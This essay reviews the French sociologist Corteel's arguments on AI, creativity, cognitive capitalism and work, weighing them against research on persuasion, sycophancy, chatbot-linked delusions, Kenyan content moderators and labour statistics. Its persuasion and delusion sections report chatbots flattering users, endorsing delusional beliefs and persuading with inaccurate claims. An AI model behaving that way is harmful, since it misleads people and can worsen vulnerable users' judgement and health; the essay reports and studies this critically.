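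The disproof is awkward for Longo's view that the correlations that emerge in computers are irreducibly different from the new things that people and evolution produce. Mathematicians had failed to find the result for eighty years, so it was not in the existing text. Longo could still say that people chose the problem and gave it its importance.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity in the extra-moral Sense* (2024), Corteel asks whether human creative force has become alienated in combinatorics, the rearrangement of existing elements. He proposes entering combinatorics as one enters the Library of Babel, losing oneself in order to find oneself. The library, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line. With 25 symbols, this makes 25 to the power 1,312,000 books, nearly all of them gibberish.

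The image of the library shows why "mere combination" is a weak objection. The library contains the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, over several volumes if necessary, along with vastly more versions that contain a mistake. Random typing would never find the disproof. Finding it is the difficult part, whether a person or a machine does it, and mathematicians also arrange symbols. Corteel could still be right to worry that people are losing their creative force, because a person can stop inventing whether or not the machine invents.

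Judging by its title on Cairn.info, Corteel's 2023 article on ChatGPT returned to the subject of our own intelligence. On one reading, the mathematical results show that some of what we call intelligence needs no experience, which would be a discovery about us as much as about machines.

### Hybridisation

Corteel thinks AI changes work more deeply than earlier computing did, because it enters the activity of thinking itself. He told Santé & Travail that a link of "psychological continuity" forms between people and these systems, which affects language and how people picture themselves and others. He calls this human-machine hybridisation, and an organisational or even anthropological break. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) also discusses AI as a source of psychological and anthropological change.

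There is some evidence that ChatGPT affects how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 280,000 videos of academic talks and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, but that would also be a form of the coupling Corteel describes.

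In a small experiment relevant to self-image, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. They may not have thought of the text as their own. The experiment does not show lasting harm, and people also remember little of a letter that a colleague drafts for them.

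Labourdette describes much the same coupling as "entanglement", a state in which a person's thinking and the machine's functioning shape each other until nobody can separate them without loss. He thinks the effect depends on the intention with which a person uses the machine, whereas Alombert thinks the coupling necessarily makes people less present. Corteel puts more weight on the organisation, which seems more realistic for an employee whose manager has chosen the tool and set the pace.

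Corteel fears that hybridisation creates "spaces of nonsense" that lead to contradictory demands and can generate madness. He adds that a worker who merely passes information along, at a faster pace and with no part in shaping the work, loses the sense of what it is for. He gives no example of a contradictory demand, but a manager might tell an employee to double her output with AI and also to check every line it writes. She cannot do both, so she will be at fault whichever she neglects.

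The idea resembles the "double bind" that Gregory Bateson and colleagues proposed in 1956 as a cause of schizophrenia. In their best-known example, a mother stiffens when her son puts his arm around her, and when he withdraws it she asks whether he no longer loves her. Later research gave little support to this theory. Conflicting demands at work are linked to stress and exhaustion, so Corteel's point about strain is plausible, but "madness" is a much stronger claim.

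### Experiments on persuasion

Corteel had already written about judgement in *De la loi des grands nombres aux grands nombres* (2020). After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political campaigns, he argued that AI influences votes by targeting our emotions and the flaws in our judgement.

The largest test of AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), gives a different picture of how it works. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those a model had tried to persuade with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about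 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, as Cambridge Analytica claimed to do, added less than one point on average. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions to the model by up to 27%. These methods worked largely by adding more factual claims to the conversation, but they made the claims less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% were inaccurate. The danger in these experiments came more from apparent facts arriving too fast for anyone to check than from the feigned emotion that the psychopath comparison would suggest.

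Effects on votes may be smaller. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

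Changing one's mind is not in itself a failure of judgement. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot, which used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Corteel himself suggested in 2020 that a simulated, artificial candidate might sharpen citizens' judgement.

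Flattery is a clearer case of harm, since it can worsen the judgement of people with no special vulnerability without their noticing. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

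### Chatbots and delusions

The evidence on psychosis is weaker because it comes mostly from case reports and medical records. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

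The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues (2026) searched the records of almost 54,000 patients in a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because staff seldom ask about chatbots, or lower, because becoming psychotic may lead people to use them more. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of the 800 million users it then had, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of them would have been ill anyway.

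These cases support Corteel's warning that conversation with a chatbot can lead people towards the worst, at least if they are already vulnerable, but they do not support his explanation. He expected contradictory demands to cause madness, whereas in most of the reported cases the chatbot had agreed with the patient too readily.

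## Work, cognitive capitalism and what Corteel proposes

Corteel's fears about judgement apply to people who talk to AI, but his economic argument also applies to people who have never used a chatbot, because it begins with what they write, click and share online.

### Moulier Boutang and the bees

The theory behind the argument comes largely from Yann Moulier Boutang, who founded *Multitudes* in 2000. In *Le capitalisme cognitif* (2007) he divided the history of capitalism into three periods. Profits came from trade and plantations under merchant capitalism and from factory labour under industrial capitalism. Cognitive capitalism, the third, has developed since about 1975 and depends on knowledge. Unlike the hours a factory owner buys from a worker, knowledge is not used up. A programmer who shares an idea still has it, and others can improve it.

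Moulier Boutang's favourite image is the bee. Beekeepers sell honey, but bees do far more good by pollinating crops, for which nobody pays. People likewise make some things for sale, but they create much more value, unpaid, simply by living and talking together. Google profits from this human pollination, since every search and click helps it improve its results and sell advertising. Moulier Boutang wants a basic income for everyone, partly as payment for this contribution.

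Other left-wing economists describe the same companies differently. In *Le(s) capitalisme(s) sur fond de révolution technique à base d'IA*, Harribey reviews a 2025 book by Dominique Plihon, who calls digital monopolies rentiers. They draw their income from controlling the cloud and AI, much as a landlord does from controlling land. On this view, people who post online are closer to tenants than to workers. The difference matters for Corteel because he says companies exploit these people, who have no employer or set hours and often enjoy themselves.

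### From a post to a product

Corteel told Santé & Travail that cognitive capitalism has two phases. In the first, the technology giants gain ownership and exclusive control of online activity that copyright does not protect, such as emails, clicks, comments and "likes". In the second, they use this material to train machines for the creative tasks that give work its meaning, and leave the tedious tasks to people.

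Suppose a cyclist writes a post explaining how to silence a squeaking brake, and her friends like it, correct it and share it. The platform stores the text along with a record of who read it and what they did next. Corteel is right that copyright does not cover the clicks and likes, but it generally does cover the post, if it is original enough, and the cyclist remains its owner. By accepting the platform's terms, though, she has given the company a free licence to use it. The company has exclusive control of the whole collection because it sits on the company's servers, and no rival can copy it all without permission. In 2024 Reddit sold Google such permission, licensing its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year.

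An AI company then trains a model on the post and billions of others, and sells the chatbot to a bicycle shop. The shop's copywriter, who used to write its repair guides, now checks the chatbot's drafts, which is the devaluation Corteel has in mind. The cyclist can still read her post and may even use the chatbot for free, so "expropriation" describes the loss of control over the whole collection of posts better than any loss of her own.

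Her individual claim would be tiny. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A post of 150 tokens would be one part in 100 billion, so if Meta had paid a billion dollars for the data, her share would have been one cent. This is a good reason to treat the matter as collective, as both Corteel and Moulier Boutang do.

Corteel's claim that the giants did all this "without the slightest regulation" is too strong, at least for Europe. When Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, data protection law required it to let them object. AI companies also took copyrighted material. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

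### Hollywood and Nairobi

Corteel illustrates the second phase with a fear behind the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, that studios would have a chatbot produce a first draft and then pay a person the lower fee for a rewrite. After 148 days on strike, the writers won an agreement that blocks this. Studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's source material or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when they give them AI-generated text. The example does not illustrate the first phase, since Corteel lists screenplays among the works that copyright protects. Studios usually own that copyright, and the agreement left open whether they may train AI on the scripts.

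As an example of mistreatment, Corteel mentioned about 200 moderators in Kenya who were seeking compensation for post-traumatic stress after watching disturbing images for hours a day. They had worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to Facebook's owner, Meta. eNCA (2026) reports 184 claimants, who also say that their dismissal was unlawful and that their pay did not reflect the danger. One recalled seeing more than a hundred beheadings. Filings in 2024 reported severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among about 140 workers.

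Their case is one of several. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, filed the first in May 2022. According to Nothias (2026), it alleges human trafficking, irregular pay and union busting. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but lost on that point in September 2024.

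In April 2026 Kenya's labour court ruled in favour of 187 former content moderators against Meta and Sama, according to an allAfrica report carried by Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). But in August parliament approved amendments that make contractors such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) write in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that this in effect frees Meta of liability. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation.

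Meanwhile, Meta ended a contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that their work included training AI on recordings from Meta's camera glasses.

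These cases are strong evidence that the moderators were mistreated, but they give little support to the two phases. The moderators sold their time to an employer, as factory workers do, and the work was neither creative nor emancipating. Corteel adds that the AI they help train may replace them. They would then lose their wages, but AI would be taking over some of the worst work there is, which contradicts his claim that it takes the best.

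### The politics of AI's owners

Corteel also objects to the politics of AI's owners. He told Santé & Travail that their right-wing libertarianism is "a nauseating and dangerous dogma" that people must fight, even though AI seems neutral. He also said that the most active forces on social networks, which supply AI with training material, promote extremely reactionary views.

Some owners fit the description, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who has long called himself a libertarian. Plihon similarly sees a "Trumpian-libertarian" alliance of political power, finance and Big Tech in the United States. But the label doesn't fit Chinese developers, who work under close state control. Libertarians also want the state to keep out of business, yet Otieno and colleagues found at least twelve meetings, agreements and partnerships since 2023 between Kenya's government and companies such as Microsoft,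 Google and Amazon. President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024, "We have changed the law." This looks more like business seeking favours from government than libertarianism.

A language model's answers don't automatically reflect its owners' politics either. David Rozado (2024) gave 24 models political questionnaires, and most scored left of centre, although such tests are a rough guide to what a model tells its users. But owners can intervene. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok was soon praising Hitler. This supports Corteel's more modest point that people can influence these programs one way or another.

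### Carbonell's rival account

The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who began by studying workers at a Peugeot factory in Mulhouse, sees much less that is new. The title of his book *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An Augmented Taylorism", 2025) refers to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who around 1900 had managers plan every movement of a job and workers simply carry out the plan. According to a review by Jarrige, in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, Carbonell argues that AI extends this method to skilled professions by splitting up and standardising the work, which gives employers more control over it.

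Carbonell argues that AI has degraded more translators' jobs than it has abolished, by turning creative work into the tiresome correction of a machine's mistakes. He calls this "machinic dispossession" and finds something similar among journalists.

Corteel shares the translator's fear that workers will merely pass information along faster, but he and Carbonell disagree about the cause. Corteel believes that AI breaks with earlier technology by entering thought itself, and that its owners' wealth begins with what everyone does online. Carbonell believes that employers are doing what they have done for over a century, and would expect them to treat uncreative jobs the same way. Carbonell's account fits the case of the Nairobi moderators better.

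In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer service agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained about 30%. The AI had learned from past conversations which replies worked best, so it passed the best agents' habits on to novices. The best agents gained little and received no extra pay for what the AI had learned from them. This resembles the capture of collective intelligence that Corteel describes, but within a single firm. However, the novices continued to perform better when the AI was temporarily down, so they had learned something. Carbonell's account of lost skill does not predict this.

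### Jobs, productivity and pay

Labour's share of national income in the United States has fallen, as it should if AI were devaluing human work on a large scale, but the decline began long before ChatGPT. Economists also blame weaker unions, foreign competition and the market power of large firms. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. If AI were replacing workers on a mass scale, output per hour should have risen faster. It rose only 2.1% in the year to that quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

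Research that tries to isolate AI's effect gives mixed results, and most of it predates the current models. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1%. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues (2025) used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. They controlled for firm-wide shocks, but the fall might still have other causes, such as a slump in hiring for particular jobs.

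Xiang Hui and colleagues (2023) found that after ChatGPT appeared, freelance writers' monthly earnings on the site Upwork fell about 5% relative to those of freelancers in less exposed fields. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the loss of meaning more directly, in experiments with over 3,500 people. Those who wrote something with AI felt less motivated and more bored when they then did a different task alone. Both findings support Corteel, though the effects are modest and neither study covers a whole career.

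### Assessment and core work

Corteel first proposes assessing needs and effects on workers before installing AI. A serious assessment would involve recording workload, errors and health beforehand, then giving the tool to some teams and comparing them with the others. Someone would also need the power to stop the project. French employers must already consult the works council, which represents staff, before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because it had started using them before the consultation was over. However, employers do not have to follow the council's opinion, and an assessment becomes outdated quickly when new models come out every few months.

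He also wants people to decide together which parts of an organisation's collective intelligence to delegate to AI, and which belong to the "core" of the job and deserve more recognition. The core would have to mean the tasks that workers and the public want people to keep doing, because a core defined as whatever AI cannot do would shrink with every new model. A firm that kept such tasks for people might lose business to a cheaper competitor, so any rule protecting them would have to cover a whole industry. The Hollywood writers got an industry-wide rule because their union bargains with all the major studios. Carbonell doubts that employers will share such decisions willingly. He calls for a "Luddite renewal", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and for democratic control over production.

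Such decisions require the "critical culture" that Corteel, Kyrou and Moulier Boutang called for in 2020. They complained in *For a critical culture of AI* that AI had entered people's lives without democratic deliberation. Citizens and craftsmen could take part only if they had time, training and access to the systems. They can inspect little of a company's own chatbot, which is one reason to prefer models they can download.

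### Running models locally

Cairn.info gives the English title of Corteel's 2025 article on local models as "Bring AI out of the clouds: Toward local use of LLM AI" (LLM means large language model). The case for local use follows from his first phase. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, explains that when someone queries a cloud service, the question, its context and sometimes attached documents travel to a distant data centre, usually outside the European Union. A local model keeps this data on site, though ANITI notes that it still uses electricity.

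Local use requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, a lag that matters little for most office work.

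But few people could run the best open models at home. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, a model needs half a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters. The small model in *Running open LLM models* (2025), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, has seven billion parameters, so it needs about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, has developed software that spreads a model of that size over at most four networked computers, each with a graphics card costing about 2,300 Swiss francs. The software does not yet work on a single home computer. Kimi K2, a 2025 forerunner of the leading open model, has about a trillion parameters. It would fill at least sixteen 32-gigabyte cards, which would cost about 37,000 francs at the same price. Raschka's three-month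 gap therefore applies to an institution with a server room, and a person with a laptop is further behind.

One French organisation, the Université du Nous, uses its own server to search its documents and make simple summaries. It sends finer analysis to an outside AI, after removing names from sensitive material. This is a small example of the deliberate delegation Corteel asks for, although the tasks that need the most thought go to the cloud.

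Much of Corteel's complaint also applies to models run locally. The bicycle shop could replace its copywriter's drafts with a local model's just as easily, and most open-weight models were trained on the same online writing as the closed ones. The subtitle of Corteel's 2025 article on OpenAI and DeepSeek ends "when Open Source Bites its Own Tail". The tail may refer to distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, treats DeepSeek's freely available R1 model as a sign of how popular the technique has become. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which were themselves trained on the public's writing.

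A few developers have tried not to take that writing without consent. When EPFL and other Swiss institutions built Apertus, an open model released in 2025, they tried to respect websites' requests to stay out of AI training, even requests made after the pages had been copied.
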